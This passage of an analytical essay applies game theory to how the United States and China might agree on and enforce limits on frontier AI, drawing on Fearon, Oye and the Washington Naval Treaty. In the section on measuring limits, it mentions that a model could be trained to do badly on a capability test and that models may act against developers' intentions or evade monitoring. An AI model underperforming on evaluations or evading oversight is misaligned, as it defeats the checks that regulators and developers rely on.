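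Goldstein and Salib would use pressure earlier. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual one. Chip controls are an obvious tool for this, but they work less well as a threat because the United States adopted them before there was any limit to enforce. A penalty that a state suffers whether or not it cooperates gives it no reason to cooperate. Washington would have to be willing to lift the controls in return for restraint and restore them after a breach, though chips already delivered would stay in China.

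Some proposals would put every large stock of chips in monitored buildings, where an inspectorate could cut the power. This is fast and precise, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. But it is hard to decide who should control the switch. A rival that could use it alone could also use it as a weapon in a war. If a shutdown required the consent of all the parties to prevent abuse, the violator could block its own punishment.

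Against smaller states, the United States and China could act as the large banks did in the 1980s. Both would have much to lose from a dangerous system built elsewhere, and together they influence most countries' access to chips and markets. But the large banks had already agreed among themselves, and each of these governments might protect an ally that committed a breach.

### The threat to disable data centres

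In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a harsher punishment, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with covert action and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing data centres.

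The threat of sabotage does not need a treaty or trust. It also addresses a problem that ordinary retaliation cannot, because sabotage would stop a project before the violator gained a decisive lead. In the earlier example of a breach that might win for good, where the lead was worth 200, any government that put its chance of success above 8 per cent was tempted to breach. A government that put its chance at 30 per cent would be deterred if it expected sabotage to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. A lower chance of successful sabotage would be enough if the attack also did other damage.

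Reaching that figure would be difficult. The attacker has to know where the project is, and it might be in one of the concealed sites that satellites miss. A state that expected attacks could spread its chips out or put them underground. Destroying a building does not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, so the attack has to come before training finishes, when the evidence is weakest. If the data centre is in a third country, an attack also punishes the host.

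The threat is also hard to believe except in an emergency. Bombing a nuclear power's territory risks a war that could be worse than losing the race, so a government might carry out the threat against a project it expected to end its independence, but not against a training run slightly over a limit. A rival could exploit this by advancing in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

If governments did believe the threat, it could make a crisis more dangerous. A state that feared an attack on its data centres would have a reason to strike its rival's means of attack first, and the rival would have a reason to attack before the sites were protected. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but a state that mistook it for an ordinary fault would not learn that it was being punished. A state might also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that had done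 nothing.

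## Agreeing on the terms before enforcing them

Two governments might fail to agree on which limit to adopt, even if they could see and punish every breach. Fearon argues that cooperation theorists neglected this bargaining, and that patience, which helps states keep an agreement, can make one harder to reach.

### Two problems in sequence

Arthur Stein in 1982 and Duncan Snidal in 1985 divided international issues into coordination problems, such as assigning radio frequencies, where states mainly need a common rule, and Prisoner's Dilemmas, such as limiting arms. Later scholars argued over which kind was more common.

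Fearon argues that almost every issue involves two problems, first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. Both sides may prefer any of several versions of an arms treaty or trade deal to no deal, yet disagree about which is best. Once they settle on one, each may be tempted to cheat.

A two-by-two game has only one cell for mutual cooperation, so it leaves out the choice between versions of an agreement. In the satellite example, that cell was worth 3 to each government. A game about limiting AI could have many such cells, some worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, and others the reverse.

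### Holding out

Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals. In one numerical example, the first deal is worth 1 a year to state A and 0 to state B, and the second is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. Without a deal, each state loses 5 a year, so either deal is much better for both states than none.

In the bargaining phase, each state loses 5 a year while it waits for the other to give in. When one gives in, its rival's preferred deal takes effect. The enforcement phase is then a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under grim trigger, in which that deal determines R, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

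Suppose both states discount the future at 10 per cent a year. The better deal is then worth 1/0.10, or 10, more than the worse one over the whole future. A state loses about 0.42 by holding out for another month, so holding out is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 4 per cent chance of giving in that month. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the difference between the deals is 20, and a 2 per cent chance is enough.

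In the equilibrium that Fearon studies, each state gives in just often enough to leave the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. When both care more about the future, both therefore concede less often. The average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the values of the two deals to the state that prefers the first, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the discount rate.

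The last column below uses invented payoffs for the enforcement phase (T = 10, P = −5 and S = −12) to show how long a breach could go unanswered before the state with the worse deal would rather cheat.

| Discount rate | Average delay before agreement | Longest unanswered breach the deal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 8.1 years |
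| 2% | 5 years | 20.3 years |

Each time the discount rate halves, the deal becomes twice as robust but takes twice as long to reach. The delay is also wasteful, because each state is indifferent between holding out for the better deal and accepting the worse one at once, so on average neither gains anything by holding out.

### How far the result holds

The same game also has equilibria with shorter standoffs, including some in which one side gives in immediately. Fearon therefore predicts long standoffs in only some cases where the future counts heavily.

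The states in this version also know each other's costs. In another version, each knows only that its rival loses between 1 and 2 a year without a deal. The state that loses less holds out longer and gets its way, and holding out is how it shows that its losses are small. Agreement then takes about three years on average at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and about six at 5 per cent. (Fearon gives roughly ten years for the first case, but that is when the tougher state would have given in, and the contest ends when the weaker one does.)

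A more serious limitation is that real negotiators can usually compromise. In standard models where they can make any offer and know each other's interests, they agree at once, however patient they are. When they are unsure of each other's interests, delay disappears in some models as the parties lose less by waiting, but grows without limit in others. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

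### The early Cold War

Evangelista explained the failed disarmament talks of 1955 as a game of Deadlock. Fearon accepts that inspection was a real obstacle before satellites. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev replied that nobody could stop a mouse from going for the cheese. But the governments expected to face each other for a long time, and Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, thought the arms race costly. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the two governments should have worked hard to make inspection possible.

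On Fearon's account, they were holding out for better terms. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He saw this advantage as the United States' strongest asset in negotiations, one that "should not be cheaply relinquished."

The two explanations differ on whether any terms would have satisfied Washington. The memorandum supports Fearon's explanation, because Dulles treats the arms race as something to trade later. The talks support Evangelista's, because the two sides were already close on the main terms in May 1955, and a government holding out for concessions should be ready to accept them when they come. Fearon answers that the arms talks were part of a larger contest over the Cold War, in which the United States expected to win much more. He may be right, but this makes his explanation hard to test, since almost any refusal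 could count as waiting for something better.

Evangelista and Fearon also disagree about who made the decisions on the American side. Evangelista argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, did not find the arms race costly and could block concessions. Fearon replies that they had no formal veto, though their testimony to Congress could have the same effect.

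Satellites later made it possible to inspect missile sites, and the argument shifted to the terms of an agreement. The main obstacles to SALT I were how many anti-missile systems each side could have, where it could put them, and which missiles would count. American military officers still complained that the treaty would be hard to verify. Fearon thinks this was often an acceptable way of saying they disliked the terms.

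### Trade talks, islands and sanctions

In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments did not make their decisive concessions until May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass in 1990 and 1993 while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades and have lost trade and investment as a result. Yet governments quickly agree to intervene together to steady a currency, where the agreement will matter for only a few months.

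This fits the prediction that states haggle longer over terms they expect to live with longer. The evidence is loose, because borders and exchange rates differ in many other ways, and Fearon had no direct measure of how much each government valued the future.

Studies of negotiations also tend to miss the cases where enforcement is the main problem. Governments that expect cheating have little reason to negotiate seriously, so researchers who study serious negotiations will mostly find arguments about terms. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly in 1996 that states sign only agreements shallow enough to enforce. Fearon replies that leaders held back by enforcement problems should be visibly unhappy about it and looking for better means of inspection, which he does not find in Washington in the 1950s. Joint economic sanctions are a counterexample to any general claim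 that agreeing on terms is harder than enforcing them, because governments often agree on sanctions and then fail to stop private traders from evading them or partners from backing out.

Cooperation theorists had foreseen part of the difficulty. Snidal suggested in 1985 that a longer future could make states care more about the exact division of gains, but thought the stability it brought would usually matter more. Robert Keohane argued that international institutions make bargains easier by linking issues, so that a state that loses on one can gain on another. Fearon adds that past agreements give negotiators an obvious point to settle on, and that a failed round of talks does more damage when it threatens a whole institution. In talks among many states, a government that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of their own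 free trade area when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled.

Nobody could use that last threat against the United States or China, because a limit on frontier AI would have little effect if either country stayed out. They also have no earlier AI treaty to borrow terms from.

### What a limit on AI would measure

The two governments would have to choose between a freeze, which suits the leader, and a ceiling, which suits the follower. They would also have to choose what to measure, and that choice can matter as much.

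A limit on computing power would constrain the United States more than China at first, because American companies have more advanced chips. It would also favor whichever country found better training methods, since those produce a stronger model from the same computing power. A limit on what the finished model can do would also cover gains from better methods, but the governments would have to agree on a test, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it.

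In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

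Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores and suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

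They argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first omission left the bargaining problem open, and the other two left the enforcement problem open.

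### The objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and listed three drawbacks of a limit based on loss.

Loss doesn't reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

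Developers could also easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Similarly, the SALT I arms control agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile.

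Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, and he proposed using it alongside "other measurements". The two companies may therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare because developers divide text into different units and train on different data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They worry more that developers could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite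 perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a new way of training was an evasion or a real improvement. Two parties could then both follow the wording of an agreement and each believe that the other had cheated.

They also point out that researchers would keep finding better methods that the limit prevented them from using, so a developer that broke the limit after two years could apply all of them at once. In the terms of the enforcement phase, T would grow with every year of compliance. They would still support a perplexity limit as a first standard that developers could improve, but would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods too.

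According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for another kind of rule, a "speed limit", on the day of the OpenAI post. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. A waiting period needs no agreed measure of intelligence, but a 14-day wait delays more progress at a company whose models already do much of its research.

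Both companies want some limit but disagree about its form, as Fearon would expect. It is harder to tell whether either is holding out for an advantage. A perplexity limit would least constrain a developer that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI fit that description from 2023 to late 2025, when, as Mowshowitz observes, its pretraining scores hardly improved, but those scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Kaplan's objections could disguise a dislike of the terms, as the officers' complaints about SALT I did, but they are good objections, and a company that only wanted to stall would have had little reason to publish its own curve.

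Both firms are under one government that could impose a rule on them. Washington and Beijing would have to settle the same questions with no higher authority to impose one. They would also find it harder to share the figures. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a government would worry more about giving a rival army that kind of information.

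### A long future and a common danger

If AI will matter for decades, governments have reason to bargain hard over the terms of the first limit. In Fearon's example, two patient governments with a discount rate of 5 per cent take two years on average to agree. That could be too long in a field where capabilities change within months.

Governments that expect the rivalry to end soon are likely to haggle less. In the earlier example of a 30 per cent chance each year that the rivalry ends, they would take about three months on average to agree. But the state with the worse deal would then cheat if a breach could go unanswered for more than about a year, so the limit they agreed on might not last.

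They could instead agree to a limit that lapsed after three years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the difference between the two deals would be worth 2.8 instead of 20, and the average delay would fall from two years to a little over three months. They would have to bargain again at every renewal, and after about 23 years the delays would add up to the same two years. But most of the delay would come later, when they might know more about what they were limiting.

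A shared danger should shorten the bargaining because each state loses more in every year without a limit. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and the same two deals, the average delay is five years if each state loses 1 a year without a deal, one year if it loses 5, and three months if it loses 20.

This works only if governments feel the cost while they are negotiating. A government that expects AI to become dangerous in 2030 may see little harm in holding out until 2029. Both sides must also fear the danger. In the version of the model where costs are private, the state that loses less by waiting gets its preferred terms. A government that fears a catastrophe therefore has a reason to hide its fear, and one that doesn't can wait. Public warnings about losing control may persuade a rival that the danger is real, but they also reveal which side is in more of a hurry.

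The states in Fearon's model also choose between the same two deals however long they wait. In an AI race, the gap between the countries changes with each month of talks. A leader that expects to pull further ahead gains by delaying, even if it sincerely wants a limit eventually, and its rival may see the delay as a breach even though they have not yet agreed to anything.

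## Changing the conditions so that cooperation can hold

States that fail one of the earlier tests can sometimes pass it by changing the payoffs, the time horizon or the number of players. Oye describes several ways to do this, and Axelrod and Keohane assess how well these methods worked in the case studies. Most of the methods have a drawback, often that they make a state easier for its rival to exploit.

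### Limiting one's own gain

A state can reduce its own gain from a breach. In an example that Oye takes from Jervis, a superpower buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones. Its own T falls because it would gain less from a surprise attack, and its rival's S rises because the rival has less to fear from complying alone. Publishing an agreement can also lower T, because breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation.

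Suppose the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and such a purchase lowers the state's T to 4 and raises its rival's S to 0.5. The lowest δ at which grim trigger restrains the state falls from 0.50 to 0.33. With a δ of 0.8, the rival must believe there is at least an 8 per cent chance that the state will cooperate, down from 14 per cent, to cooperate itself.

The method fails where the same equipment serves attack and defence. AI has few equivalents of a purely defensive weapon. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a defender fix them or an attacker exploit them.

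### Giving hostages

A state can also put something of its own at risk. Members of alliances often station troops on an ally's troubled frontier, where an attack on the ally would kill their own soldiers, which makes the ally harder to abandon. Oye compares this to a finding about firms by the economist Oliver Williamson. A firm that buys general-purpose trucks can use them elsewhere if a deal collapses, but a firm that pays for specialised training or machine tools to serve one partner cannot recover the money, so it has a stronger reason to keep the deal.

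A hostage makes a state less tempted to breach an agreement but leaves it worse off if its rival cheats. Suppose it lowers the state's payoff from cheating a cooperative rival (T) from 5 to 4 and its payoff from being cheated (S) from 0 to −2. The state then needs a δ of only 0.33 to keep its word under grim trigger. But at a δ of 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile only if the state sees at least a 30 per cent chance that its rival will cooperate, up from 14 per cent without the hostage.

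Advanced AI chips would make weak hostages, because their owner could switch them from permitted work to a forbidden training run as soon as an agreement collapsed. Data centres that a rival could shut down would make better hostages, but few governments would give a rival that power over their most important ones.

Persuasion can change payoffs with fewer resources. At the SALT I talks, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, hoping to change what the Soviets thought they stood to gain. But a rival can easily suspect that such lessons are self-serving. If the country that is behind in AI warns that the technology is too dangerous to develop quickly, the leader may take the warning as only a request to slow down.

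### Linking issues

Rivals usually deal with each other on several issues at once, so they can link a single-round game to one that will continue. In Oye's example, a government fears that a partner will devalue its currency and inflict a one-time loss on the government's reserves. The government can threaten to retaliate in trade, where the two will keep dealing with each other.

A link can also sustain a restraint that would otherwise narrowly fail. The government that sees a 30 per cent chance each year that the rivalry will end has, as a result, a yearly δ of 0.665. If its breach would stay hidden for two years, it needs a δ of at least 0.71 to hold back, so it would cheat. But if the victim would also cancel a trade arrangement on discovering the breach, cheating would be unprofitable as long as the arrangement was worth at least about 0.5 a year to the violator, a quarter of what the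 restraint itself is worth.

However, a trade quarrel could then end the restraint on AI. If the trade arrangement had a 10 per cent chance each year of collapsing for reasons unrelated to AI, and its collapse also ended the AI limit, δ would fall to 0.60. The trade arrangement would then have to be worth about 1.6 a year, three times as much. Cancelling the trade would also hurt the victim, so the violator might doubt that the victim would do it.

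### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each should scrap. Three months later the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy. It limited their total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy, and stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years.

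Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which its naval planners considered the minimum for defending its home waters, and Hughes offered 60. American codebreakers learned from Tokyo's telegrams that it would accept 60 if it had to. Japan accepted in return for American and British promises not to add fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan made the same promise about several of its own island groups.

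The link made sense because a battleship is worth less when it has nowhere nearby to refuel and repair. Without strong bases in Guam or the Philippines, an American fleet would have reached Japanese waters after thousands of miles with little support. The promise therefore lowered the American T and raised Japan's S. Washington also gave up little by making it, since Congress had shown little interest in paying for the bases. Other agreements at the conference extended the bargain. One replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried American planners. In another, nine powers promised to respect China's independence and territory.

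The three largest navies kept to their battleship limits as long as the treaty lasted. The link may explain only part of this, because all three governments wanted to spend less on ships after the war. Battleships were also easy to limit without inspectors, because they took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch.

Competition moved to ships just outside the treaty's definition of a capital ship, which covered warships that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty set no total for cruisers below that limit. The navies built cruisers right up to it, and some Japanese and Italian ones secretly exceeded it. A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers in 1927, but the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals in London in 1930.

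The wider bargain broke down over China. Japan's army began to seize Manchuria, in north-east China, in September 1931. In February 1932 Henry Stimson, by then Secretary of State, wrote in a public letter that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines without new fortifications partly because it relied on the promises about China. Yet Washington neither left the naval treaty nor fortified the islands. Punishing Japan this way would have meant paying for ships and bases during the Depression and giving up a limit that still kept Japan's navy smaller than the American one.

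Japanese officers who resented the ratio meanwhile gained influence. Japan demanded equality, and when the others refused, in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed. The bargain had held for more than a decade. It ended because one party no longer thought the terms were good enough, even though everyone could see whether the others were complying.

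### Dividing a large step into small ones

Oye gives the example of trading 30 billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil. If one side has to deliver everything first, the other is tempted to keep it all and give nothing in return. If they divide the deal into 30 equal exchanges, neither can steal more than a billion dollars' worth before the other stops. Oye thinks arms reductions and withdrawals from territory also become easier when done in increments.

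Short steps can also let a rival respond sooner. The government with a yearly δ of 0.665 has a quarterly δ of about 0.90, because 0.90⁴ is roughly 0.665. If each side can see and respond to a breach within the quarter, the quarterly δ is the one to compare with the threshold. With R = 3 and P = 1, a response that takes a year deters a breach only if T is below about 7, but a response within a quarter deters it even if T is 21.

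Quarterly steps help only if a rival can notice a breach sooner. If the rival still took a year to notice, a government would behave as before, because shorter steps do not make it more patient. On AI, quarterly steps would therefore help with activities that both sides can observe, such as the opening of a registered data centre to visitors, but would do little about a training run at a hidden site.

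Small steps also take time. A plan of twelve quarterly steps lasts three years, and if the rivalry has a 30 per cent chance of ending each year, there is about a 66 per cent chance that it ends before the plan is finished. The last step is also a problem, because a state that cheats on it loses no later steps. The series therefore has to lead to something that both sides want to keep. For AI, the early steps might be exchanges of test methods and notices of large training runs. The later steps might establish a limit with regular inspections, an arrangement that either side would lose by cheating.

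### Writing rules, watching each other and starting small

Oye recommends that states define breaches in writing, so that they retaliate only against conduct both sides regard as a breach. This helps them recognise breaches, but the definition takes time to negotiate and encourages each side to do things that fall just outside it, as the cruiser builders did. Companies already disagree about how to measure AI capability for a written limit.

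Shared monitoring makes a breach more likely to be detected and shortens the delay before a response. However, inspectors may learn secrets, and the available methods are much weaker against hidden sites than known ones. Oye adds that creating rules and institutions can itself demand "an extraordinary degree of cooperation". Rules and institutions are therefore more useful for strengthening existing restraint than for starting it between governments that agree on very little.

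A small group can usually agree more easily than a large one, but it gains less, and it may harm outsiders who retaliate. In the 1930s several countries formed exclusive trading zones, and both Britain and the United States lost markets. Britain secured preferential access to its empire and tried to undermine other countries' agreements, while the United States lowered trade barriers for selected partners. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI could likewise lead other countries to race or to ask to join. Starting with two parties works best where no third country is close behind.

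### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh establishes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Officials had discussed AI during trade consultations just before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

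The American and Chinese texts are nearly the same. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council side by side. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. It promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council uses "in November 2026".

Neither passage limits what either country may build. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan contains no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China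 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The dialogue could change how each government sees the danger, and so the payoffs it believes it faces. The incident channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack. However, Berkowitz (2026) found in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Unlike the Soviet-American commission on SALT I, which had a treaty to interpret, these officials have no agreed list of breaches to discuss.

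The same Chinese list includes a reciprocal tariff reduction covering 30 billion dollars. The two governments could tie that reduction to conduct on AI, but neither has done so. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place in November. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and two days before that meeting EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

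Neither government appears to have published any result of a November exchange, such as a shared test or a definition of a serious incident. In a four-point statement issued the same day, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). At the wider summit that day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

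### Human control of military AI

On 20 November Bessent announced a more specific understanding, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

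Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military understanding, so the details rest on what one side said afterwards. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Bessent's two phrases also differ, since one covers any military decision and the other only major actions. The word "involved" is vague too, because it could describe a person who approves a whole campaign or one who approves each target.

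The pledge gives the two governments a rough shared idea of what counts as a breach, which they lacked before. It does not help either of them detect one, because a weapon looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the target. In peacetime, each government may want human control whatever its rival does, because it doesn't want its own weapons to start a war. If so, the game is close to Harmony. The temptation to break the pledge would come in a war in which machines could react faster than people, and a pledge without inspection would be weakest then.

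### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an agreement among more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

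Independent checks would help most, if governments gave the checkers real access, because they could reveal breaches sooner. A wide membership could also bring in countries that supply chips or host data centres, but it would add players with different interests. The proposal does not yet include a penalty. Trump's opposition to global rules makes American agreement doubtful, at least to anything binding.

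| Measure | What it could improve | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Beliefs about the danger and about the rival | The gain from racing |
| Incident channel | Telling an accident from a breach | Finding a breach that the rival hides |
| Military AI statement | A shared idea of what is forbidden | Seeing or punishing a violation |
| Manchester Compact, if states adopt it | Disclosure and outside checks | The temptation for the two leaders to race |

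### A first step or empty words

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) acknowledge that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement, but argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. In repeated-game terms, regular meetings give each side more chances to reward or punish the other, and make it less likely that a misunderstanding ends the relationship.

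To illustrate the second effect, suppose a restraint has a 10 per cent chance each year of collapsing because one government mistakes an accident for an attack. With a patience of 0.95 and no other risk, δ is 0.855. If the incident channel halved that chance, δ would rise to about 0.90. That would be enough to sustain a restraint that needed a δ of 0.88, such as one with T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and a response after two years.

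Sceptics reply that there is no existing restraint on AI capability to preserve. A promise doesn't change the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a government that planned to race would lose nothing by attending a dialogue, so its attendance is weak evidence of which game it is playing. Talks could even do harm if they persuaded the public that someone was handling the problem, or gave a government cover while it pulled ahead.

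The sceptics are right about a limit on AI capability, which would need agreed terms and some way to check them. They are less convincing about incident warnings, because both governments would sometimes gain from a warning even without a treaty to enforce it. Andres found in the laboratory that communication can also help players settle on cooperation when the payoffs already allow it.

The incident channel offers a way to learn which view is closer to the truth. A government that used it to report an embarrassing accident in one of its own laboratories would be making a sacrifice, so its rival would have more reason to believe it next time. If the channel carries only complaints about the other side, or nothing at all, the two governments will have gained little from it.
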